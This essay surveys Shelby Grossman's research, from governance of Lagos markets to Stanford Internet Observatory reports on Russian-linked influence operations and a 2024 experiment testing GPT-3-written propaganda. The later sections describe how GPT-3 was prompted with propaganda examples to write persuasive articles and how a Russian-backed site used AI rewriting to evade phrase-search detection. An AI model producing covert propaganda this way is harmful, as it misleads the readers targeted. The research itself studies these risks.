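# Shelby Grossman: political scientist and researcher on online influence and safety

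## Career in outline and the study of markets in Lagos

Shelby Grossman is an American political scientist who first studied informal trade in Nigeria and now works on online influence, artificial intelligence and child safety. She received a PhD in government from Harvard in 2016, was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law in 2016–17, and was an assistant professor of political science at the University of Memphis from 2017 to 2019. She then joined the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research programme on abuse of the internet. Her profile from those years at Stanford's King Center on Global Development listed online disinformation alongside comparative politics and sub-Saharan Africa as her interests. Since 2025 she has been a professor of practice at Arizona State University's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism.

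Grossman recounts in *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets*, her book on the Lagos markets, that she had planned to write her dissertation on how Lebanese trading communities in Nigeria organise themselves. In the summer of 2010, she struggled to get Lebanese businesspeople to agree to interviews. At the end of that summer she visited Lagos for the first time and wandered around the markets. The Nigerian traders were also secretive, but less so, and she decided to study how they organised themselves instead.

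### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to steal

A typical Lagos market has a few hundred shops, selling anything from mobile phones to baby clothes, and a market association runs it. The association's leaders, usually traders elected by the others, collect fees for rubbish collection and security, settle quarrels and deal with the government. Grossman reports that 91 percent of the city's traders belong to such an association. Alison Post, a political scientist at Berkeley, cites this figure in *Informality and Politics in the Global South* (2022), a review essay on three books about informal economies.

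Traders need the associations because the courts do little for them. In *The politics of order in informal markets* (2016), a working paper that preceded the book, Grossman cites World Bank figures showing that a standard commercial dispute in Lagos took 447 days to resolve and cost 62 percent of the sum claimed, compared with 34 percent in Cape Town. A trader who buys smartphones sold as new and finds that they are refurbished will usually have to take the loss, unless somebody in the market can put pressure on the supplier.

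Political scientists use the term private governance for the rules and enforcement that a non-state group, such as a traders' association, supplies to its members. A leader with the power to padlock a cheating trader's shop can also padlock an honest trader's. Barry Weingast called the same problem in governments "the fundamental political dilemma of an economic system", and Grossman applies it to markets, asking why a leader with that much power would help traders instead of robbing them.

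Grossman opens the book with two markets in the centre of the city. One is a wine market of about 1,000 traders, named in the working paper as Oke Arin. Its leader investigates customers' complaints, confiscates substandard or falsely branded wine and sometimes fines the seller. If a supplier sells a trader bad wine, the leader may organise a market-wide boycott of that supplier. In the other market, the leader collects money for ten security guards at $83 a month each, but there are only four guards and they get $56 each. Traders there pay for waste collection that seldom comes, and the leader does nothing when a supplier cheats one of them. Both men are strong leaders with the authority to lock a trader's shop, so strength cannot explain the difference between them.

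### Counting the shops

No usable list of the city's traders existed. Market leaders keep accurate lists but guard them because tax collectors would also want them. So Grossman started with the state waste agency's list of markets. Research assistants extended it on foot and then counted the shops, which numbered 52,830 by Post's account. The team selected shops at random and gave interviewers directions to each one. In one electronics market, an interviewer might be told to go to building 616, climb to the second floor, turn right and find the third mobile phone shop.

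Grossman ran the survey in 2015 with Meredith Startz and a field team they had built, reaching 1,179 traders in 199 markets. In *Africa's informal markets have far more structure and self-governance than you'd think*, a review of the book for Good Authority, Zainab Usman of the Carnegie Endowment found it remarkable that a PhD student with a few assistants had managed a trader census in a city of more than 20 million. By comparison, the World Bank's 2009 survey of Nigerian firms had covered ten microenterprises in each state.

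Grossman measured how well a leader governs by what the traders say about him. For the working paper, she averaged their answers to four questions: whether the association represents their interests, accounts honestly for the fees it collects, warns them about customers who take goods on credit and never pay, and helps to resolve disputes. In the book, her main measure of the threat from government is who owns the land. A local government can collect rent from a market on its own land and has the right to demolish and rebuild it, but it can do much less to a plaza with a private landlord. Grossman supplemented the quantitative analysis with four case studies of individual markets.

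A paper from the study won the African Politics Conference Group and *African Affairs* prize for the best graduate student paper of 2015/16. *World Politics* published the article, *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets*, in 2020, and Cambridge University Press published the book in 2021. The 2016 working paper combined the 2015 survey with one from 2013, for a total of 1,878 traders in 269 markets, so its results are not interchangeable with those in the article and the book.

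### Why a threatened leader behaves

Grossman argues that leaders govern well when they have something to fear from the state. She assumes that they are self-interested and want to keep their position and the income that comes with it. The threat comes mostly from the chairmen of local governments, many of whom hope for higher office. According to Grossman, their prospects depended on one patron, the former state governor Bola Tinubu, who judged them by the revenue they raised, the public support they kept and how far they modernised their area. An ambitious chairman therefore has reasons to raise traders' fees and replace old markets with new ones, in which the existing traders often cannot afford a shop.

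A market leader can threaten back only if traders will act together, by closing the market for a day, marching to the state government or voting as a bloc. One party dominated Lagos when Grossman did her fieldwork, so a local government chairman's career depended more on the party's nomination than on the election, and a noisy protest could lose him that nomination. The party's state chairman, Henry Ajomale, told her that in one local government the party had replaced its chosen candidate after protests. But traders will not turn out for a leader who has been pocketing their fees, so a leader who expects to need their support has to leave the money alone.

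That accounts for honest bookkeeping, but Grossman gives a different reason for a leader to police bad wine, which annoys the sellers. Every dispute gives officials an opening to interfere. When a customer complains to a regulatory agency about a bottle of fake wine, the agency uses the complaint to extract money from the market. By punishing cheats himself and passing on the names of dishonest suppliers, the leader gives officials fewer excuses to come in.

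The local government repeatedly tried to demolish a market in the north of Lagos. The market's leader mobilised the traders, took the local government to court and blocked four attempts at renovation. In early 2018 the market's leaders appealed to the state governor through a newspaper, politely reminding him of their votes by professing loyalty to the ruling party and saying they wanted him to win a second term. Grossman doubts that the leader could have mobilised any traders if he had been extorting from them.

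The argument has two conditions. First, the leader must be strong enough to control what goes on inside the market. Dabiri, another of the book's cases, faced government interference and was still poorly governed because its association was weak. Second, the theory works better where traders sell different things. Traders who compete with one another have little reason to share what they know about a crooked supplier, since each gains a little when the shop next door gets cheated, and they are harder to unite for a protest. Oke Arin, Grossman's leading example, is a market of wine sellers, so it supports the first condition better than the second. It does not refute the second, because Grossman claims only that competition makes good governance less likely.

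Grossman's findings run against a large literature. Robert Ellickson, who studied cattle ranchers in 1970s California, wrote that order often arises spontaneously, and other scholars have treated private institutions as substitutes for a weak or absent state. On that view, politicians would be expected to leave the wine market alone. But Oke Arin faces heavy government intervention, while the market with the missing guards has a far less intrusive local government. Grossman is not recommending predatory politicians, nor does she describe a state that helps. Elinor Ostrom had argued that governments can support self-governing groups by bearing some of the cost of monitoring, but officials in Lagos bear none of it and benefit traders only by accident.

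### What the survey can bear

The statistical support for the argument is uneven. In the working paper's comparison of strong associations, the predicted share of traders reporting honest accounts was 93 percent where the local government regularly intervened in market disputes and 79 percent where it did not. That estimate is based on 66 markets and is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Warnings about bad customers were no more common under governments that intervened. Land ownership had no relation to honest accounting and a weak one to warnings.

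The book's models give the theory more support. Post reports that associations on government land score higher on representing traders and on honest accounting, and that the effect appears mainly in markets with a variety of products, as the theory predicts. The expected pattern did not appear for dispute resolution or for traders' freedom to complain. The dispute resolution result matters because keeping disputes down is one of the two reasons Grossman gives for a threatened leader to govern well.

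A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the threat or the good leader came first. Orderly markets may prosper and then attract greedy politicians. Grossman wrote in 2016 that she could not "definitively rule out the possibility of reverse causation". Her best evidence against this is land ownership, since a plot does not become public because its market is well run. Markets on public land could still differ in other ways. They are not obviously richer, as shop rents were about 15 percent higher on private land, but they were much more likely to have leaders who serve for life, and such leaders warned traders about bad customers more often. The working paper's regressions on land did not control for whether leaders serve for life, though the book's do.

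Another possibility is that good traders move to good markets, but Grossman reasonably counters that moving was hard. A new lease required two years' rent in advance, about $2,910 for the average trader, and two-thirds of those who answered the question said that moving would be difficult or very difficult. Even in the worst-governed markets, traders had stayed for about five years on average, compared with eight in the best. Overall, the evidence against the old view that interference ruins private order is stronger than the evidence that interference creates it.

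Reviewers liked the book, but their main criticism was that it doesn't explain why some leaders are strong. Usman credited Grossman with dismantling a false choice between private governance and government, but asked whether leaders' strength comes from skill, standing in the community, experience or chance. Post, who had read a draft at a workshop for the book, raised the same question and also asked why a licensing agency would not step in where a strong leader leaves bad suppliers alone. The working paper gives a partial answer by attributing strength to accidents of history. One association became strong because thugs were harassing traders when it formed, and it won a following by lobbying for help against them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes half of the theory depend on luck.

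In *Informal Institutions in Comparative Politics*, Ilia Murtazashvili and Jennifer Brick Murtazashvili (2024) read Grossman's study alongside books by Nadya Hajj and David Skarbek. They concluded that self-governance can be significant even where the state is present, in refugee camps and prisons as well as urban markets. They treat private and public governance as imperfect alternatives, and they think the useful question is why private governance works better in some places than in others. In her study, Grossman tries to answer that question for Lagos.

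The evidence hardest to reconcile with the book comes from Oke Arin itself. Nwankwo (2019), in *Spatial politics and gendered strategies*, studied eighty Yoruba women who traded there in 2015 and 2016, and many of them described the market association as oppressive and extortionate. Its officials seized goods and collected more for waste disposal than they passed on. Nwankwo and Grossman were probably studying different associations. The women described one led by an *iyaloja*, or "mother of the market", who owed her post to politicians. A rival association of mostly Igbo men, who deal in wine and imported food, fits Grossman's description better. Some of its history also fits her theory, since it closed part of the market for a day and won the right to collect its own members' dues. This association's officers also admitted to keeping a surplus from the waste fees to run the office. The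 quality of governance can therefore vary between neighbouring stalls, depending on the trader's association, which is hard to detect in a survey that assigns each trader to a single association.

Grossman expects market leaders and politicians to collude against traders only rarely, because such deals are hard to sustain where nobody trusts anybody, though she acknowledges in her 2019 appendix to *The Politics of Order in Informal Markets* that collusion complicates the argument. Nwankwo's account, in which politicians appoint the *iyaloja* and she spends her days at political meetings, suggests that collusion may be more common than Grossman expects.

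### Other studies in Nigeria

In *Evidence from Lagos on Discrimination across Ethnic and Class Identities* (2017), Grossman and Dan Honig tested whether rice sellers in one Lagos neighbourhood charge different people different prices. They ran an audit experiment, sending trained buyers to make real purchases while presenting themselves as higher or lower class. Each buyer and each seller took part in several transactions, which let the researchers separate the effect of class from the habits of a particular haggler. Sharing an ethnic group with the seller made little difference by itself, but among buyers from a different ethnic group, those who appeared to be of high class paid more per unit than those who appeared to be of low class.

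With Alisha Holland, Grossman used the 2015 survey again to study why traders in licensed markets often do not help the government remove street hawkers, who take business from them. Lagos banned hawking in 2011, but four years later hawkers were all over the city. In *The collusion trap* (2023), which Grossman also lists as "The Collusion Dilemma", Grossman and Holland argue that traders as a group would gain if hawkers were removed, but individual traders profit from having them around. One such trader, a fabric seller Nwankwo met in Oke Arin, sent her assistant out to sell on the main road when the shop was quiet. Weak enforcement makes it harder for traders to act together, and their failure to help weakens enforcement further.

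In northern Nigeria, entire communities resisted the polio vaccine. Grossman, Jonathan Phillips and Leah Rosenzweig argue in "Opportunistic Accountability", an article in *Comparative Political Studies*, that refusal could be a way to bargain for other services. Both sides wanted the children vaccinated, whereas citizens usually gain leverage by threatening to withhold something that only the government wants. In their account, the threat still worked because the communities valued vaccination less than the government did and could wait longer for it, so delay hurt the government more. The government improved other services to resolve refusals and prevent new ones. The article uses the case to illustrate a bargaining model and does not establish how many families were bargaining and how many simply did not want the vaccine.

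## Covert state influence campaigns and the Stanford Internet Observatory

In 2019 Grossman returned to Stanford to study influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them. She joined the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), which had opened that June with a team of three. Two years later it had ten full-time staff and was working with 76 students. Its founding director was Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, and its research manager was Renée DiResta.

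SIO's founders thought social scientists had been slow to study the harms of technology, partly because they could not get the data. Physicists and astronomers had long pooled resources to build large instruments, and the founders wanted the observatory to do something similar for research on abuse of the internet.

Much of the data came from social media companies. When Facebook or Twitter found a network of accounts that misled people about who ran it, the company removed the accounts and shared data on them with SIO. The researchers read the posts, looked for related websites and accounts elsewhere online, and published a report. In April 2020, for example, they examined a network of Twitter accounts whose owners claimed to live in Sudan, Yemen, Somaliland and other places. The accounts claimed an interest in domestic politics, but SIO concluded in *Blame it on Iran, Qatar, and Turkey*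 (2020) that their main purpose was to attack Iran, Qatar and Turkey, the regional rivals of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

Grossman was a research scholar at SIO and co-wrote several of these reports. In her entry on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women in political science, she described her research focus as disinformation and social media in Africa and listed her Nigerian studies as other projects. The work needed her experience in studying African politics, because it is hard to tell whom a Facebook Page is helping without knowing who the politicians are. For example, one Page in the Central African Republic belonged to a network that existed to promote Russia, but it supported an opposition politician and criticised the president for trusting Russia. At least one commenter responded by defending the president and the Russians.

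### Russia-linked Pages in Africa

*Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019) was SIO's first large report on the continent. The investigation began with a leaked internal document from the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, which the Dossier Center shared with SIO. According to the document, Wagner had created Facebook Pages aimed at Libyans, a claim the Daily Beast also reported in September 2019. The document included a sample post from one Page, "Libya Gaddafi", which also appears in SIO's report.

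The researchers found that Page and then ten more that resembled it. Six of the 11 were created on December 25, 2018. Every Page was presented as Libyan, but most of each Page's managers were in Egypt and none were in Libya. About 200 posts appeared word for word on more than one Page, and the Pages' follower counts jumped at the same times. Facebook confirmed that the Pages belonged together, then gave SIO data on two related networks it was already investigating.

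The report covers 73 Pages and seven Instagram accounts. The Pages were aimed at six countries: Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mozambique and Madagascar. They had posted more than 48,800 times and received 9.7 million likes, comments and other interactions. Facebook attributed them to companies tied to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who had also funded the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company that ran a covert social media campaign around the 2016 US election. In a Washington Post article, *Russia wants more influence in Africa. It's using disinformation to get there* (2019), Grossman wrote that the networks Facebook removed had covered eight African countries and that Facebook had found most of the Pages itself.

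In the United States, the IRA had set up groups on opposite sides of an issue and encouraged them to clash. The African Pages mostly promoted unity behind leaders Russia supported. In the Central African Republic, they praised the president, a peace agreement and a beauty pageant held with Russian help, and accused France of trying to recolonise the country. In Sudan, they backed whoever was in power, before and after a coup. The Libyan Pages supported two rival candidates, the general Khalifa Haftar and Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, which Grossman and colleagues interpreted as hedging.

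Most of the Pages posed as local news outlets and mainly published slanted but ordinary items, often copied from elsewhere, rather than outright falsehoods. But six days before Mozambique's election in October 2019, one Page falsely claimed that the opposition had agreed to let China dump nuclear waste in the country. The post got 2,200 likes and 23 shares, and several users doubted it in the comments.

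The interaction counts are a poor guide to how many people the Pages reached. Grossman and colleagues thought the audience was probably in the many millions, but their report gives reasons to doubt this. A Congolese Page that never had more than 716 followers got 1,183 reactions to its first post and went on to average about 770 interactions per post. A busier Page in the Central African Republic, with about 1,200 followers, averaged 33. Each of the four Mozambican Pages got at least 1,200 likes on a generic welcome message. Somebody was probably buying likes, and nobody outside Facebook could tell how many of the 9.7 million interactions were genuine.

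It was also hard to establish who was responsible. SIO said in its online summary of the report that it could not verify the leaked Wagner document, and for the other five countries the researchers relied on Facebook's attribution. They suspected that some of the Sudanese Pages were not part of a common plan. The three Congolese Pages mocked and praised the same politicians at different times and hardly mentioned Russia, and the researchers' best guess was that they reflected local infighting. Grossman told Voice of America that the activity fitted Prigozhin's commercial interests and only "to some extent" those of the Russian state. StopFake republished the interview as *Facebook Moves to Curb Russian Interference in African Politics*.

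### Why governments hire outsiders

An Egyptian marketing firm may have produced the Libyan Pages. Grossman and the social media researcher Khadeja Ramali used this case in *Outsourcing Disinformation* (2020), an essay on why governments pay companies to run disinformation campaigns. They identify deniability as the main benefit, since a government can blame a rogue agency if a platform exposes the campaign. The government can also switch firms if a platform bans the first one. Egyptian labour is cheap, and Egyptian staff probably understood Libyan politics better than people in Russia would.

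The essay's leading example is Smaat, a Saudi marketing firm. In December 2019 Twitter suspended 88,000 accounts that it linked to the firm, some of which had denigrated the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Smaat also tweeted in defence of Dunkin' Donuts, another of its clients. Grossman and Ramali saw an opportunity for advocacy groups to press ordinary companies to stop hiring firms that also run propaganda. Western firms do such work too. Facebook removed a network run by CLS Strategies, an American communications company working for the Bolivian government. Because the company had disclosed its client, the US government had no power to limit its part in the campaign.

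DiResta, Grossman and Siegel (2022), in *In-House Vs. Outsourced Trolls*, developed the idea into a theory and tested it. They argue that governments outsource for deniability and to get newer methods than an established state institution is likely to have. If so, a contractor's propaganda should differ from a government agency's. They compared Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, with the privately owned IRA, since both had run covert campaigns about the war in Syria, where Russia intervened in September 2015.

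DiResta and Grossman had already studied GRU posts for a 2019 white paper, *Potemkin Pages and Personas*. The US Senate's intelligence committee had asked SIO to analyse posts that Facebook had attributed to the agency and removed in or before 2018. The GRU's main Syrian project was the Inside Syria Media Center, which claimed to collect information from sources on the ground but promoted President Bashar al-Assad and attacked his opponents. It published long articles under the names of invented journalists, one of whom, "Sophie Mangal", had a profile on the question-and-answer site Quora. It then used these personas to offer the articles to other websites.

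In this technique, called narrative laundering, a story that starts with a state passes through sympathetic or careless publications until readers can no longer see where it came from. SIO counted 142 web domains that had reposted the centre's articles, according to *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks*, its summary of the white paper. But the centre's 5,367 Facebook posts averaged only 0.1 likes each.

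The IRA instead spread its content about Syria across many of its existing accounts and pages on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, using memes and short messages tailored to each account's or page's audience. These posts drew more engagement than the GRU's long articles did on the same platforms. DiResta and colleagues also accounted for laundering by tracing the GRU articles that other sites had reposted and counting the reactions, comments and shares those copies received on Facebook. The IRA's engagement was still higher. Most of the GRU's 2,014 English-language articles were never reposted.

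The comparison fits the theory but is a weak test of it. It involves two organisations from one country working on one war, and they differed in much more than ownership. An intelligence service with a long history of planting articles might have continued whether or not the Kremlin had a contractor available. The posts also contain no evidence about why the Russian government used the IRA. Before the article came out, DiResta and Grossman had already seen how little response the GRU got on Facebook, so that result could hardly have surprised them. According to the article, attribution is too imprecise to test the theory on a larger set of campaigns.

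### Engagement, belief and behaviour

Counting likes and shares also favours the organisation that was trying to get them, while the GRU often had other aims. An American military law journal cited an article on Crimea from one of the GRU's fake think tanks. When GRU hackers stole documents from the World Anti-Doping Agency, their own Facebook posts about the theft got little attention, but Wired and the Guardian covered it. A journalist or an official can read and believe a planted article without leaving any trace on Facebook, and DiResta and colleagues say they could not measure such readership.

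High engagement does not show that anybody changed their mind. People share posts they already agree with, and some of the IRA's engagement may have come from click farms, businesses that sell fake likes. Christopher Bail and colleagues looked for persuasion more directly, using survey data on the attitudes and behaviour of 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users. They found no evidence that IRA accounts had changed these users' opinions or voting decisions. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020), which reports Bail's finding, studied a broader population over a longer period and found that users behaved differently after contact with the IRA. That difference does not prove influence either, since people may encounter trolls just when they are becoming more interested in politics. *In-House Vs. Outsourced Trolls* is therefore evidence of which kind of propaganda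 gets a reaction, but not of which kind persuades people.

Grossman's study of Libya avoided some of the problems with data on removed accounts by starting from an event. In April 2019 Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli, the seat of the internationally recognised government. For *Slanted Narratives, Social Media, and Foreign Influence in Libya* (2022), Grossman, Katie Jonsson, Nicholas Lyon and Lydia Sizer collected 16,662 Facebook posts about the attack, in Arabic and English. Facebook displayed the countries where a Page's administrators were located, so the researchers could compare each post's slant with where it came from.

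More than half of the posts came from outside Libya. Posts from countries allied with one side tended to favour that side. Those from Turkey, for example, tended to favour the Tripoli government, and those from the United Arab Emirates tended to favour Haftar, as Libya-Analysis noted in *Journal of Quantitative Description Article Examines Bias in Social Media* (2022). But many Pages had no slant, and a small number of hyperpartisan ones produced the correlation. Libyans reading about the attack would therefore have seen a lot of foreign content, much of it fairly neutral, along with a few strongly partisan Pages.

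An administrator's location is only a rough clue to who is behind a Page. A Page with administrators in Turkey could belong to the Turkish state, a Turkish newspaper or a Libyan exile. Location can also mislead about which country is responsible. Most managers of the Pages that SIO had tied to Wagner were in Egypt, so counting by location would have attributed Russian propaganda to Egypt. The study describes what was on Facebook during the attack well, but it cannot separate covert state campaigns from ordinary partisanship.

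Grossman also studied whether people believed misinformation, whereas the Libya study measured what people could have seen. She worked with Josh Goldstein and Meredith Startz, who had run the 2015 Lagos survey with her. Most research on COVID-19 misinformation had surveyed frequent internet users in rich Western countries. "Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation in Nigeria", published in *The Journal of Politics*, used a sample of middle-class Nigerians in cities, many of whom did not use the internet. They had been recruited before the pandemic and were surveyed more than once in its early months.

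Opposition supporters and social media users were more likely to believe anti-government misinformation, but no more likely to believe other false claims about the virus. This suggests that politics mattered more than a general tendency to believe rumours, although a correlation cannot show whether social media spread the anti-government claims or attracted people already inclined to believe them.

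Surprisingly, people's overall belief in misinformation had no relationship with their willingness to be vaccinated several weeks later. Partisanship and ethnicity predicted hesitancy, and men were more likely to believe misinformation but also more willing to take a vaccine. Respondents answered early in the pandemic, before any of them could get a vaccine, so their answers may not match what they later did. Even so, the finding counts against the common assumption that correcting false beliefs will by itself raise vaccination rates. It also fits Grossman's earlier argument about the polio campaign in northern Nigeria, that communities could refuse a vaccine for reasons unrelated to whether they believed it was safe.

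### What the platforms choose to share

SIO's reports on removed accounts depended on companies that decided what to look for, remove and hand over. The data leave out campaigns on services that did not share data, and campaigns that the companies never detected, which probably include the most skilful ones. Grossman and Ramali described Facebook and Twitter as the two most transparent platforms, but the African operation also used public WhatsApp and Telegram groups. SIO left open whether the operation had used private chats too.

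This selection affected what the researchers could conclude. They compared the GRU and the IRA on Syria because nearly all the material Facebook had firmly attributed to the GRU was about Syria. Selection also makes the apparent rise of hired propagandists harder to interpret. The Oxford Internet Institute found private firms running political disinformation in 25 countries in 2019 and 48 in 2020, and SIO saw a similar trend in its own unpublished data. DiResta and colleagues caution that this does not mean governments were running fewer campaigns themselves. Platforms were finding more operations they could attribute to firms, which may be easier to identify than the ministries that paid them.

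DiResta and colleagues published data for their article, but privacy rules kept them from releasing everything they had used, so other researchers could not fully check the work. Collecting data independently, as in the Libya study, partly solves this problem, though that study also relied on a feature that Facebook had chosen to offer. Grossman later worked with Samantha Bradshaw and Miles McCain on *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* (2023), which used a collaboration with industry to study how platforms moderate content. Such projects let outsiders examine decisions that are normally hidden, but only while a company is willing to take part.

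SIO also helped build an academic field around trust and safety, the work of preventing and handling harm and abuse on online services. Grossman co-edited its *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* and taught Stanford courses on the subject and on open source investigation, or research using publicly available information. The observatory also ran an annual research conference and a Teaching Consortium, and Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, gave money for a curriculum. The journal covered much more than propaganda. In "How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries", Olivia Borge, Grossman and four colleagues tested Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and found that 53 percent of English searches brought up a suicide prevention hotline, compared with 13 percent of Spanish ones.

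## The experiment on AI-written propaganda

In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, Grossman wrote the section on misuse in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* with Antoine Bosselut and Ben Newman. The Stanford report covered large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The three expected these models to make propaganda cheaper, more convincing and easier to tailor to particular readers. People in Russia had recently paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article for one disinformation campaign. Native speakers write convincingly, but hiring them risks exposing the operation. With a language model, a government would need only a few editors to correct the mistakes.

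Bosselut, Grossman and Newman also expected investigators to lose some of their methods. Disinformation websites often plagiarise, so a researcher can expose them by searching the internet for a phrase from their articles. If a model writes every article from scratch, the search finds nothing. They hoped AI models would be good at detecting AI-written text, but warned that any detector will sometimes flag honest writing, and that an arms race might follow.

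In October 2021 Grossman took part in a workshop on these risks. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on that workshop. As far as Grossman and her co-authors knew, nobody had yet compared AI-written propaganda with real propaganda to see which persuaded more people.

### Eighteen articles by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) made that comparison. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University wrote the paper with Jason Chao, Grossman and Alex Stamos of SIO, and the Stanford political scientist Michael Tomz. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci, a large language model, which is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes new text in response to a prompt.

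The researchers started with six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They chose articles over tweets to make the test harder, since language models tend to do worse as a text gets longer.

One of the six propaganda articles falsely claimed that Saudi Arabia would help pay for Donald Trump's wall on the Mexican border. The researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the article that stated its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as a guide to style and structure. GPT-3 then wrote three articles about the wall. The researchers discarded outputs that were much shorter or longer than the originals, but did not otherwise select for quality. They also summarized the claim the original was meant to convey in a one-sentence "thesis statement": "Saudi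 Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". They did the same for an article on American drone strikes, one on sanctions against Iran and Russia, and three about Syria, for a total of 18 GPT-3 articles.

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed US adults through the company Lucid. They turned away people who failed attention checks and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 respondents. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the two remaining topics, only one of which was about Syria, and rated those statements too. Someone who read about drones therefore rated the claim about the wall without an article, and that rating became part of the baseline for the wall. At the end, the researchers told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and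 might be false.

Of respondents who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis statement, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read a GPT-3 article. The originals raised agreement by 23.0 points and the GPT-3 articles by 19.1 points, or about 83 percent as much. Washington Monthly (2023) reported that the original propaganda had persuaded about half of its readers. However, roughly half of the readers who agreed would have agreed without reading it.

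Two of GPT-3's three articles on the wall were significantly less persuasive than the original, as was one of its articles on Syrian oil. On most topics, each GPT-3 article was about as persuasive as the original, and a few poor articles lowered the average.

The researchers then tested whether a little human help made the AI-written articles more persuasive. Someone read all 18 articles and found two that never made the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6 percent, and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. Separately, the researchers edited the prompt as a fluent English speaker might, replacing the sentences from the original with their own thesis statement and improving the writing in the example articles. Agreement was then 46.4 percent, or 52.7 percent when they counted only the most persuasive of the three outputs on each topic.

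| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis statement | Gain over no article | Gain relative to original propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-topic outputs removed | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best output on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

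### Agreement and belief

The last row of the table does not show that GPT-3 can beat human propagandists. Tom Stafford, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a review for the newsletter Reasonable People, points out that discarding the weaker articles necessarily raises the average. The researchers picked the best articles using the same answers they then averaged, so some of those articles probably scored well by chance. A fairer test would use one group of readers to choose the best articles and another to measure them, and would also discard the weakest human-written articles.

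The authors offered the figure to illustrate what a propagandist who tested articles could do, and Stafford notes that their main claims do not depend on it. Stanford HAI, which had funded the experiment, wrongly attributed the result in *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) to editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point, when it came from keeping only the highest-scoring article on each topic.

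Stafford praised the study's rigour. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance and published their data, and Stafford was 90 percent sure that a repeat would give the same result. The more serious objection is about what the result means, because respondents read an article making a claim and were then asked whether they agreed with it, while the control group read nothing. A respondent with no strong view on Syrian oil might reasonably suppose the claim could be true because they had just been told it.

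The researchers do not answer this objection directly. They did ask respondents whether each article was trustworthy, aimed to report the facts, was well written and had an author whose first language was English. GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals on all of these measures, but the researchers included them to address a different concern, that the design favoured GPT-3. If they had misread an original's main point, given GPT-3 the same misreading and then tested readers on it, GPT-3 would have had an unfair advantage. The extra measures are a reasonable answer to that concern, although the standard was low, since only 38.7 percent of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. The measures do not show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

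Stafford's objection is weaker against the comparison between GPT-3 and the human writers, because both groups of readers had just read an article. But it makes the comparison less interesting, since if people were mostly repeating what they had read, any readable text that stated the claim would score about the same. The data partly fit this explanation, since removing the two articles that did not state the claim closed about half of the gap. But more than half of the people who read the original propaganda did not agree with it, so they were not simply repeating it.

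Stafford also doubts that an answer given moments after reading is good evidence of lasting belief, or of how people would bet or vote, and the survey could not test this. In the Stanford HAI article, Goldstein cautioned that the topics were foreign policy issues on which many people have not made up their minds, and that AI-written propaganda might have less effect on their choice of candidate. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could do a propagandist's writing, but much weaker evidence that the writing changes minds.

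### A Russian-backed site adopts AI

The survey is now five years old, and GPT-3 davinci is several generations behind the models of 2026. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a real campaign. It examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied its stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

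Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles posted before and after the switch, between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months. They used those months because the site had slowed down just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. The site also drew on a wider range of sources. Their measure of topic diversity, which captures how mixed the topics are within each article rather than across the whole site, rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

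They then surveyed 880 Americans about 20 articles on the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Stafford's objection applies here too, because Wack and colleagues largely copied Goldstein and colleagues' measure. Their wording may make the problem worse, since they asked respondents whether they agreed "with the author of the piece".

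The finding on output does not depend on the survey, and the 2021 experiment could not have shown it. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes at the site might have contributed. The model let the operators slant mainstream stories, which they could not do by copying. It did not replace expensive writers, since copying had already been nearly free. It also made phrase searches ineffective, as Bosselut, Grossman and Newman had predicted, although the researchers could still match many stories to their sources by the facts and pictures.

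DC Weekly's most successful story, which members of the US Congress repeated, falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real, so that invented stories like this one would seem credible. If so, most of the AI-written articles only had to look normal, and the persuasiveness of a typical one matters less than either survey's design implies.

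### What newer models can do

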